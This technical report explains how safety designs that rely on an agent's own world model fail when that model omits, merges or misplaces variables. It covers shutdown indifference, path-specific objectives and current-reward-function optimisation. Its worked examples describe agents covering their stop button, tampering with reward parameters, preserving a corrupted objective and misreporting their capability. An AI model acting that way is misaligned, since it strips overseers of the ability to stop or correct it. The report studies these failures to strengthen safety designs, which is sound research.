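# How safety designs that rely on an agent's own world model fail when that model is wrong

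## The real world, the designer's diagram and the agent's model

A planning agent is a computer system that uses a world model, its learned account of how the world works, to predict the result of each available action, and then takes the action with the best predicted result. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to build such agents so that they have no reason to resist shutdown, tamper with the source of their reward or manipulate people. The proposals examined here change what the agent is trying to achieve inside its world model, so that the unwanted behaviour brings no predicted gain. The proofs that these designs are safe rely on a causal diagram drawn by the designer. The agent plans with its learned model instead, so the proofs may not hold for the agent where that model differs from the diagram.

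### Planning with a learned model

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model keeps what is useful for predicting and acting, so it may omit a variable that matters a great deal to a safety engineer but helps with neither.

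The mathematician Lionel Levine gives a stricter version. For Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a world model is a pair of rules. One gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and the other gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Add a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the pair fixes a probability distribution $Q_\pi$ over complete futures $\tau$. The agent then picks the policy that maximises

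$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)],$$

where $u(\tau)$ is the utility of a future. The real environment does not appear in this formula. $Q_\pi$ comes entirely from the agent's model, and the world may or may not behave that way. Levine's illustration is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. There is nothing wrong with the drone's goal, and it will set the pizza down in traffic.

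Training produces these models, without engineers writing them by hand. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that can predict how its environment evolves.

### The designer's diagram

Designers reason about what an agent has an incentive to do with a causal influence diagram, which adds decision and utility nodes to a causal graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed graph without cycles. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and they have no outgoing arrows. Round chance nodes stand for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that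 information when it chooses. The graph contains no numbers, so to calculate anything the designer has to add, for each node other than the decisions, a function or probability table that gives its value from the nodes pointing into it.

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 for finishing its shift and 0 if its supervisor stops it. The supervisor tries to press the stop button with probability 0.2. Before the shift starts, the robot can cover the button, which disables it but reduces the robot's utility by 1. The designer's diagram has a decision node for whether to cover the button, a chance node for whether the supervisor tries to press it, a chance node for whether the robot stops, and a utility node. Arrows run from the decision and the attempted press to stopping, and from stopping to utility. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to utility because covering the button reduces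 utility by 1.

Leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Covering it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. So an unprotected robot covers the button, even though its reward contains no term for the button.

### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. The formal definition in *Agent Incentives* relies on a thought experiment. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable and $U$ the total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have taken under some decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility when $X$ takes that value while everything else follows from the decision the agent really made. There is an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

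$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is the information the agent has when it decides.

The robot's optimal policy is to cover the button, and it expects a utility of 9 from doing so. If it still covered the button and lost 1 unit of utility for it, but was stopped exactly as often as with the button uncovered, its expected utility would fall to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Because the two values differ, the robot has an instrumental control incentive over stopping. It has no such incentive over the supervisor's attempt to press the button, because covering the button doesn't change how often the supervisor tries to press it, and the same test leaves the expected utility at 9.

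A first check can usually be done from the diagram's arrows alone, without the arithmetic. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The robot's diagram has such a path through stopping but none through the press.

If there is no path, the decision cannot change utility by way of $X$, whatever the numbers are, so there is no incentive. If there is a path, the theorem shows only that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers. For example, if the supervisor never presses the button, the diagram keeps all its arrows, but leaving the button alone is now worth the full 10, so controlling the stop adds nothing and the incentive is gone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore hold that a diagram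 can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. For the same reason, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) put "possibly" before the conclusion in the slides for their tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*.

The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.05, the robot still has an incentive to control whether it is stopped, since disabling the button for free would raise its expected reward from 9.5 to 10. But using the cover would reduce its reward by more than that gain, so the robot leaves the button alone. The cover would break even if the probability of a press were 0.1.

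The one-sidedness is convenient for a safety designer. If the designer cuts every path that runs from the decision through a dangerous variable to utility, no choice of numbers can bring the incentive back. However, this requires knowing the causal relationships, a condition that *Agent Incentives* lists among its limitations. It also matters whose account of those relationships the graph shows.

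### Environment, diagram and world model

The environment, the designer's diagram and the agent's world model are three separate things. The environment is the actual robot, supervisor, button and wiring. The designer's diagram is the graph the designer uses to prove that a safety design works. The agent's world model is what the robot uses to predict the results of its actions.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a modeller can lump variables together, split them, or leave some out. For instance, the modeller can draw the whole state of the world as a single node, or give the agent's reward function (the rule, usually a program, that turns information about the world into a reward number) a node of its own. The modeller can ask whether the agent has an incentive to alter the reward function in particular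 only if that function has its own node. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues also state the assumption that a causal influence diagram models an agent that "knows" the set-up it faces, because someone designed or pre-trained it for that set-up.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) drops part of that assumption. It uses one diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for the true structure of the environment and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for the agent's beliefs about it. It needs the distinction to separate a true answer from an honest one. It still assumes that both diagrams contain the same variables, setting aside what it calls ontology mismatch. The agent's diagram can therefore have the wrong arrows or the wrong probabilities, but it cannot lack a variable.

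An agent can choose badly just because its diagram has the wrong arrows. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which a human tests whether an AI system reports its own capability level truthfully. The human can see the true level and deploys the system only if the report matches. The system's own diagram has no arrow from its capability to the human's decision. In that diagram, the human learns about capability only from the report and wants to deploy weak systems. The best policy in the system's model is therefore to report low capability. A highly capable system does so, and the human never deploys it. The system gets a payoff of −1, whereas a truthful report would have given it 1.

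Foxabbott and colleagues add in a footnote that the "ground truth" diagram may only represent the outside modeller's beliefs. A designer's diagram should be read the same way, because it can be wrong about the environment. This report deals with a separate problem, where the designer's diagram is right about the environment but the agent's model is wrong.

An agent's incentives should be analysed relative to the model for which the agent is optimal, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) briefly remark in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They had in mind their own method, which places an agent in an environment that contains a dangerous path and gives it an objective that ignores effects along that path. Applied to a diagram of the environment, the graphical test would show a dangerous incentive. But the agent maximises its return in an edited diagram, with the problematic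 arrows removed, so its incentives should be read from that one.

The remark has a less comfortable consequence for an agent that plans. Such an agent picks the best policy according to $Q_\pi$, so the model for which it is optimal is its own world model. When a designer deletes an arrow on paper, the robot's incentives change only if the deletion reaches the corresponding arrow in the robot's model, and there may be no corresponding arrow. (Agents that learn a policy by trial and error, without explicit planning, complicate this, since experience can reinforce whatever works in the real environment.)

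*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) reserves "instrumental control incentive" for a model of reality and uses "intent" for a closely related notion evaluated on the agent's beliefs. The path test is the same for both. Under either term, the test for a planning agent applies to the model it plans with.

### Three ways for the models to differ

A belief-dependent design is a safety design whose guarantee holds inside the agent's world model, and holds in the real world only if the model matches it. Such a design has to refer to something, such as a reward function, a stop button or a person's preferences. The reference can fail through omission, merging or misplacement. Omission means the world model has no variable for that thing. Merging means the model has one variable where the designer's diagram has two or more. Misplacement means the model has the variable but connects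 it to the wrong causes or effects, or carries its effect through another variable.

The robot's model might omit the variable for stopping. From past shifts, the robot has learned that its pay averages 8 when the panel is bare and 10, less the cost of the cover, when the panel is covered. The model's only arrow runs directly from the decision to pay. The graphical test would find no path through stopping, because the model has no such node, but the robot would still cover the button. Omission can also be harmless. If the model includes nothing about what the cover does, and the robot expects 8 with or without it, the robot sees only the cost of the cover and leaves the button alone.

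The robot's model could merge two of the designer's variables, the supervisor's attempt to press and the robot's stopping, into a single variable, "stoppage". Stoppage has probability 0.2 when the panel is bare and 0 when it is covered. The robot cannot influence the supervisor's choice in the designer's diagram, but it can in its own model, because there the choice and its result are the same variable. A designer therefore could not use this model to treat the two differently.

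As an example of misplacement, suppose the supervisor always walks up to the panel before pressing the button. The robot's model includes the walk, the press and the stopping, but in the model it is the walk that stops the robot whenever the panel is bare. The press is a variable with no arrow leading out of it. A design that refers to the press would therefore have a variable to adjust, but adjusting it would make no difference to the robot's plans.

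All of these robots, apart from the innocent one, value leaving the button at 8 and covering it at 9. On ordinary shifts, watching them or checking their forecasts of pay would not distinguish them from a robot whose model matched the designer's diagram. Carey's thesis contains a simple mathematical example of the same problem. A decision $D$ is 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ copies it. In the first diagram, utility is $W + D$. In the second, it is $2D$, with no arrow from $W$. Both give the same utility for every decision, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive over $W$. To see the difference, someone would have to set $W$ independently of $D$, just as someone would have to press the robot's button without the usual walk.

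### Four belief-dependent designs

Current-reward-function optimisation makes the agent score every predicted future with the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from plans that change that function later. Path-specific objectives count only the effects of an action that do not pass through a delicate variable. A delicate variable is a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, that the agent should not use as a means to its ends. Utility indifference adds a compensation term on shutdown, so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone stops it. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns reward only in an erasure event, when its answer is hidden from everyone and an automatic process scores it. The oracle therefore has nothing to gain from the effect of its answers on readers.

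## Why a learned model can omit, merge or misplace a variable

Training determines whether a learned model includes the variables that these designs refer to, since engineers don't put them in by hand. A variable gets in if it helps the model score well in training, and that score usually measures how accurate the model's predictions are on average.

### Rare events

Engineers commonly train predictive models with log loss. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next event, and its loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the event that happened. Suppose the supervisor presses the robot's stop button once in 10,000 steps. A perfect model foresees every press, so its loss on presses is zero. A cruder model treats the press as pure noise and gives it a probability of 1/10,000 at every step, whatever the supervisor is doing. Its average loss on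 the press is

$$-0.0001\log_2 0.0001 - 0.9999\log_2 0.9999 \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits per step}.$$

So modelling presses better could save at most 0.0015 bits per step. The same limit applies if the model ignores the press when it predicts other things, because a variable can't carry more information about the rest of the world than its own entropy. Over a million steps, with about 100 presses, the total saving is less than 200 bytes. A robot that also has to predict its camera images could easily save more by predicting shadows slightly better.

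Log loss is infinite if a model assigns zero probability to a press and one then happens. But underestimating the frequency of presses by a factor of a hundred adds only about 0.0005 bits of loss per step.

An event that is rare at each step barely affects the one-step training loss, but its probability accumulates over the many steps of a plan. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, the chance that a button press ends a shift of about 2,200 steps is roughly 0.2, the same probability that led the robot to cover its button in the earlier example.

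A large network with spare capacity may still learn to represent the press. The calculation shows only that the training loss does little to make it do so.

### Models that predict only reward

Some agents plan with a model that engineers never train to predict observations. They train it to predict rewards, and also value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent to the environment if, for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every value function $v$ the agent uses,

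$$\hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $r$ and $P$ are the environment's rewards and next-state probabilities, and the hats mark the model's versions. Future rewards are often multiplied by a discount factor, but that doesn't change the argument here. The two sides can agree even when $\hat P$ is very different from $P$.

The earlier robot that learned only its average reward, which was 8 when the panel was bare, passes this test perfectly even though its model does not represent stopping.

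Value equivalence holds relative to the rewards used in training, but safety designs work by changing what the agent maximises. Utility indifference, for example, compensates the robot in futures where someone stops it. To value that compensation, the robot needs the probability of being stopped, and its model contains only the 8. Retraining on rewards that include the compensation would fix this case, but the robot would have to go through real shutdowns and receive the compensation for them.

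This kind of training also does nothing to preserve a variable that doesn't affect reward, such as how the supervisor feels about finding the button covered. If the model omits that variable, a path-specific objective meant to protect the supervisor's feelings would have nothing to refer to.

### Merged variables

A model that has one variable in place of two can predict well and still give no definite answer about what happens when someone changes that variable. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show this with an invented medical example. Blood contains two kinds of cholesterol. LDL tends to cause heart disease and HDL tends to prevent it, but the researchers in the example know only about total cholesterol. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, which gives these proportions:

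| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, the average risk is 0.61. A model that contains only total cholesterol would learn that number, which is the right forecast for someone whose total happens to be medium. But if a doctor sets a patient's total to medium, the risk is 0.1 if the doctor raises HDL and keeps LDL low, and 0.8 if the doctor raises LDL and keeps HDL low. The average risk in the whole population is 0.48, so setting the total to medium could lower or raise a patient's risk. Spirtes and Scheines add that a randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would give a single number for whichever drug the doctors used and would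 not show that another drug might have given a different one.

Researchers once put patients on different diets to change their total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that some of these experiments found that higher cholesterol lowered heart disease, while others found the opposite. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for some sets of interventions, no causal model containing only total cholesterol and heart disease gives correct predictions, whichever one it treats as the cause.

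The general rule for linear effects comes from Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*. Let the merged variable be a weighted sum $A = \sum_j \alpha_j A_j$, and let each component $A_j$ have an effect $\beta_j$ on the outcome. The effect of raising $A$ by one unit is

$$\sum_j \beta_j d_j, \quad \text{where } \sum_j \alpha_j d_j = 1$$

and $d_j$ is how far the intervention moves component $j$. Say the total is a plain sum, a unit of LDL adds 2 to some measure of harm, and a unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising the total by one unit then adds 2 or subtracts 1, or does something in between, depending on the mixture. The mixture ceases to matter only if each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. Otherwise, in the kind of estimation that Tsao and colleagues study, the estimate is right for interventions that happen to move the components in the same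 proportions as the original data did, a condition they consider contrived.

Some merges are harmless. In a second version of the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3. But the same merge is not harmless for another disease in the example, whose risk depends on HDL alone and so still varies with how the total is reached.

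The robot's merged variable, "stoppage", combines the supervisor's attempt to press the button with the robot's stopping. Suppose a designer tells the robot to plan as if it could not influence stoppage. If that means holding the supervisor's attempts fixed, covering the button is still worth 9 and the robot covers it. If it means holding the stops themselves fixed, covering is worth only 7 and the robot leaves the button alone. The merged model happens to give 7, so the robot behaves safely. The same instruction would fail with a model that merged stops by the supervisor with stops from overheating. The designer wants the robot to keep itself cool but not to interfere with the supervisor, and with one variable for both kinds of stop, the robot will either neglect its cooling or cover its button.

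Training does little to separate such variables. If the button fails once in 1,000 presses, the attempt and the stop differ once in 10 million steps on shifts with a bare panel. Giving each its own variable reduces prediction loss by at most about 0.0000025 bits per step.

### Wrong arrows that fit the data

A model can also have every variable the designer needs but connect them wrongly, without making any worse predictions. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys economists' research on this problem in people. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same statistical independences among their variables, and no amount of passive observation can tell such graphs apart. Graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where two unlinked variables both point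 into a third.

Suppose the supervisor's decision to stop the robot switches on a warning light and trips a relay that cuts the power. In the robot's model, the light instead prompts the decision, which trips the relay. Both the true graph and the robot's graph link the light to the decision and the decision to the relay, and neither has two arrows pointing to the same variable, so they fit the same records equally well. But the robot's model predicts that the supervisor will decide to stop it less often if it tapes over the light, when in reality this would not affect the decision. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the supervisor's decision that the designer's diagram doesn't contain.

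(The earlier robot that mistook the supervisor's walk for the cause of stopping is a slightly different case. Its graph isn't Markov equivalent to the true one, and fits the data only because the walk and the press always occur together.)

How much a wrong graph matters depends on what the agent uses it for. Someone who only forecasts from what they observe does just as well with a Markov-equivalent graph as with the true one, but someone who might intervene on any variable needs the true graph. Most decisions fall between these cases. Ambuehl and colleagues report a precise condition from the economist Ran Spiegler for a person who chooses one action, observes nothing beforehand and cares about a fixed set of outcomes. This person judges the action's effects correctly, whatever the true probabilities, if and only if the action and the outcomes form an "ancestral clique" in some graph equivalent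 to theirs. In an ancestral clique, an arrow connects every two variables, and nothing outside the set causes anything inside it.

Spiegler's condition does not mention the variables between the action and the outcomes. A robot satisfies the condition if its model has one arrow from covering the button to stopping and another directly from covering the button to reward. The robot judges every action correctly, even though stopping has no effect on reward in its model. The model is good enough for earning reward, but it is useless for a safety design that adjusts the effects of stopping.

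A causal graph that isn't equivalent to the true one can mislead even someone who only makes forecasts. Someone who believes that salt affects blood pressure, which affects lifespan, and that salt and lifespan have no other connection, will infer the correlation between salt and lifespan by multiplying the correlations of the two links. If the true correlation between salt and lifespan is zero, the squares of the two link correlations can add up to at most 1, so the inferred correlation can be as high as 0.5, when each link's correlation is about 0.71. Ambuehl and colleagues report that longer chains can bring the inferred correlation arbitrarily close to 1. An agent that makes long plans by chaining separately learned links can make the same error.

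Acting on a wrong graph may not soon reveal the mistake, because the agent's actions help produce its data. In another of Spiegler's examples, the Dieter's Dilemma, a person mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause. A supplement hides the symptom but doesn't affect the disease. While the person takes little of it, the symptom and the disease are correlated, so the supplement seems worth taking. If they always take it, the correlation disappears along with the symptom, so the supplement seems pointless. They settle at an intermediate dose, where the data seem to justify what they are doing. The example assumes that the person never checks the graph itself against the data.

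*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a false model that is even more stable. A tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise without it. On every day with a ritual, the false model and the true one both predict a sunrise. Only skipping the ritual could show which model is right, and the tribe expects that to be a catastrophe. Similarly, a robot that always covers its button never finds out what would have happened if it had left the button uncovered.

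Their other main example is an omission. A colonial governor whose model has no variable for people breeding snakes pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting to wipe them out. Instead, the bounty doubles their number. Here the chosen action does expose the error, but only after the snakes have multiplied. Halpern and colleagues show that if an agent never considers the true model, its behaviour may not settle. In one of their examples, the agent switches between two actions forever.

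### The argument from capability

One objection is that any agent capable enough to worry us should have learned the variables that matter, because an agent with a poor model should make poor decisions. Two theorems support this objection.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and chooses optimally under a very large family of such changes. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the agent's choices determine the whole causal graph over the causes of its utility, along with all the graph's probabilities.

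The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Imagine a driver who must choose between a valley road and a hill road without being able to see either. The valley road is better by 1 if the valley is dry and worse by 3 if it has flooded. An observer wants to extract the probability $p$ that rain causes a flood. The observer announces a lottery. With probability $q$, they make it rain and leave the valley to flood or not as it naturally would. With probability $1-q$, they make it rain and keep the valley dry. The hill road's expected advantage is

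$$q\,[3p - (1-p)] - (1-q) = 4pq - 1,$$

so the best choice switches from the valley to the hill at $q = 1/(4p)$. If the driver switches at $q = 0.5$, then $p$ is 0.5. The observer repeats the procedure with rain prevented, this time mixing in a guaranteed flood. If the chance of a flood without rain comes out at 0.1, the driver's choices have revealed that rain causes floods as well as how often it does so.

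The probabilities can still be recovered approximately if the agent falls short of the best possible utility by a small amount $\delta$. The error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the weakest causal links may become undetectable.

However, the result does not apply to the robot with the stop button. The theorem covers only causes of utility, so an agent could ignore a person's distress if that distress never affected its score. The family of changes is also very broad, including every way of fixing, shifting or flipping a variable regardless of the others, and every random mixture of these. A robot would have to distinguish the relay from the supervisor's decision if it trained on days when someone trips the relay without that decision or blocks it afterward, but few robots do.

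Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the causes of its utility. The driver's choice of road, for example, does not affect the rain. In a shutdown problem, the decision does change those causes, because covering the button affects whether the robot stops, and stopping changes its utility. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, but these proofs don't cover them.

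*General agents contain world models* does allow actions to change the world. It considers an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and that succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer who watches how the agent responds to different goals can recover an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

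$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a fixed $\delta$, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The observer again has the agent choose between two goals. Both involve trying the action the same large number of times, but one is to get the result at most $k$ times and the other is to get it more than $k$ times. The observer estimates the probability of the result from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches goals. For an optimal agent, a transition with probability 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the bound on the error is about 0.06.

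The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 1/10,000, an estimate of zero satisfies the error bound until $n$ reaches about 20,000, even for an optimal agent. According to the paper, agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance need not learn some low-probability transitions. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not learn any transition probabilities.

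The theorem also assumes that the list of states is given and that the agent observes the full state of the environment. If the designer's states distinguish an attempted press from a stop, the agent therefore sees the difference from the start, whereas in practice it may not. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out a permanent shutdown. It does not determine the direction of causation between two variables that change in the same step, so the robot could satisfy every condition and still be wrong about the warning light.

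Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that cannot see the whole state and agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals must refer to the hidden states themselves, such as making the relay trip twice, whether or not the agent can see the relay. Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes, as they do when an engineer scores a robot on its sensor readings.

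Little research has directly measured how accurate learned models are in the places a safety design needs. *General agents contain world models* reports a small experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers trained agents on increasing amounts of random experience, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. The average error in the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth of goal the agent could handle with an average shortfall of no more than 4%. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which is encouraging for extracting models from imperfect agents.

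Average error is the wrong statistic for safety, though. That environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If a model put half the probability for one action in one state on the wrong next state, the average error would rise by only 0.0005, and that action could be the one that covers the button.

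## Current-reward-function optimisation

The program that computes an agent's reward usually runs on a nearby computer. If the agent's actions can reach that computer, the agent could get more reward by rewriting the program. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this gain by having the agent evaluate its plans with the current version of the program.

### Scoring the future with today's function

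Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward parameters at that time, meaning the stored numbers or code that fix how the reward function scores a state. At time $k$, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last time step. A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

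$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on the reward parameters. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that would be in place at that time, so a plan that sets the parameters to "always give the maximum" gets a very high total. The other agent scores every predicted state with the reward function it has at time $k$. Its action at time $k$ can't change $\Theta_k$, because those parameters were already in place when it chose the action.

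*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes a standard agent, which predicts the rewards it will receive, from a current-reward-function optimiser, which predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. The optimiser therefore needs a world model that predicts states, not only reward and value.

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Bill Hibbard later proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain.

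Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped that condition. They proved that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless modifications, as long as it predicts the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program scores the future with whatever function it will have by then, it sends the command. If it uses its current function, it predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, and it leaves the bug alone. (It might still fake the position on the board, which would be tampering with the inputs to the reward function.)

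The name "current-RF optimisation" comes from Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering paper, published in 2019 and revised in 2021. Farquhar and colleagues interpret approaches to reward tampering as special cases of path-specific objectives.

### Considering or ignoring future changes

The formula doesn't specify what the agent predicts about its later actions. If the agent's reward parameters change during a task, it will pursue a different objective from then on and may undo its earlier work. This is called time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has at that point. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will keep guiding its actions, even if the parameters change.

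Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two reward parameters, each either +1 or −1, set how much a rock and a diamond in the goal area are worth at each time step. The user wants diamonds, but the parameters start wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The user stands on the agent's direct route around a wall and corrects both parameters if the agent passes. The grid also has two tiles that flip the parameters when the agent steps on them.

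To keep the numbers small, suppose there is only one rock and one diamond. The table shows the reward per step that each agent predicts once it has finished pushing, ignoring time lost on detours.

| Plan | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tiles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass the user | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond parameter | 2 | 0 | 1 |

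The standard agent flips the diamond parameter and collects both objects. The TI-considering agent predicts that it would collect the diamond after meeting the user, which its current reward function scores at −1, and that it would collect both objects after flipping the diamond parameter, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. So it walks around the user and collects the rock. The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will collect the rock whatever it does to the parameters, so it has no reason to avoid the user or detour to the tiles. It takes the direct route, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent then collects the diamond as the user intended.

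The TI-considering agent does badly here because its first reward function was wrong. Its incentive to preserve the function is useful when the function is right and the danger is a hacker or an accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

A TI-considering agent may also remove its own exploration, the trial actions that let it learn about the world, because exploring typically lowers expected utility, as Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016. Errors in its world model may then go uncorrected, as with the robot that always covers its button. A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections, but Everitt and Hutter point out that correcting its reward function may not correct those of any helper agents it has built.

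The two kinds of agent also need different predictions from a world model. A TI-considering agent works backwards, finding the best final action for every possible state and setting of the parameters, then the best action before that, and so on. It therefore has to predict the parameters as well as the state, while a TI-ignoring agent has to predict only the state.

### Three assumptions

In the diagram for a TI-considering agent, a path still runs from its action through the next reward parameters to its next action, and from there to a later state and its score. The agent may therefore have an instrumental control incentive over the parameters. Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that the agent can only gain by preserving them.

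The reward function must be private, which means that its parameters may affect the state of the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the parameters, the agent may want to change them to convince those parties that it will cooperate.

The reward function must also be uninformative. Once the agent knows the current state and action, the parameters tell it nothing more about the next state:

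$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may alter its reward function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning its score for time $t$ may depend on the state at $t$ but not on the parameters in use at $t$. Giving a robot a bonus for running the newest reward software would break this assumption, because installing a new version would raise the robot's score even under the current function.

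Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function at all. The proof of this needs only the privacy and state-based assumptions, not uninformativeness, because the agent plans as if its later actions would not depend on later parameters.

A designer might deliberately break the state-based assumption by making the utility function penalise every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues thought this unnecessary in 2016, and it would also discourage useful changes, such as ones that make the agent compute faster.

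The privacy and uninformativeness assumptions both require certain arrows to be absent from the designer's diagram, but the agent's choices depend on whether its own model contains them. Suppose people read a robot's reward parameters, but the robot's model has no arrow from the parameters to anyone's behaviour. The privacy assumption is then false, yet the robot expects no gain from changing the parameters. If nobody reads them but the model has the arrow, the assumption is true and the robot still has an incentive to change them. The state-based assumption, which concerns the reward function's code, also depends on the model, because the model determines what counts as the state.

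### When the model omits the reward function

If the agent's model has no variable for its reward parameters, the agent has no incentive to tamper with them or to protect them. Everitt and Hutter state that an agent will not try to preserve its utility function if it does not consider it possible for that function to change. Everitt and colleagues had proved a version of this result in 2016 for agents that ignore the effects of self-modification. Such an agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it, so it may follow either. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

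Suppose an agent in the gridworld has 20 steps left, and the shortest route for delivering the rock crosses the tile that flips the rock parameter to −1. That route takes 5 steps, leaving 15 steps of reward. A route around the tile takes 6 steps, leaving 14. An agent whose model omits the parameters expects a reward of 15 from the short route and takes it. Both parameters are then −1, so its later self keeps the goal area empty, which earns 0 under the original reward function. A TI-considering agent with an accurate model would foresee this and take the longer route.

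A TI-ignoring agent would cross the tile even with an accurate model, because it plans as if the change would not affect what it does next. It never needed to predict the parameters, so the omission does not affect it. But the omission removes the difference between the two kinds of agent, so the TI-considering agent loses the protection for which the designer chose it.

TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents can differ again after an accident has damaged the reward function. If a TI-considering agent's model later acquires the missing variable, the agent has an incentive to preserve the damaged reward function, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would let the user repair it. This follows from the claims about preservation, and it could be serious. Everitt and Hutter argue that a corrupted objective is often much worse than a broken sensor or motor, because the agent keeps working competently towards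 the wrong goal.

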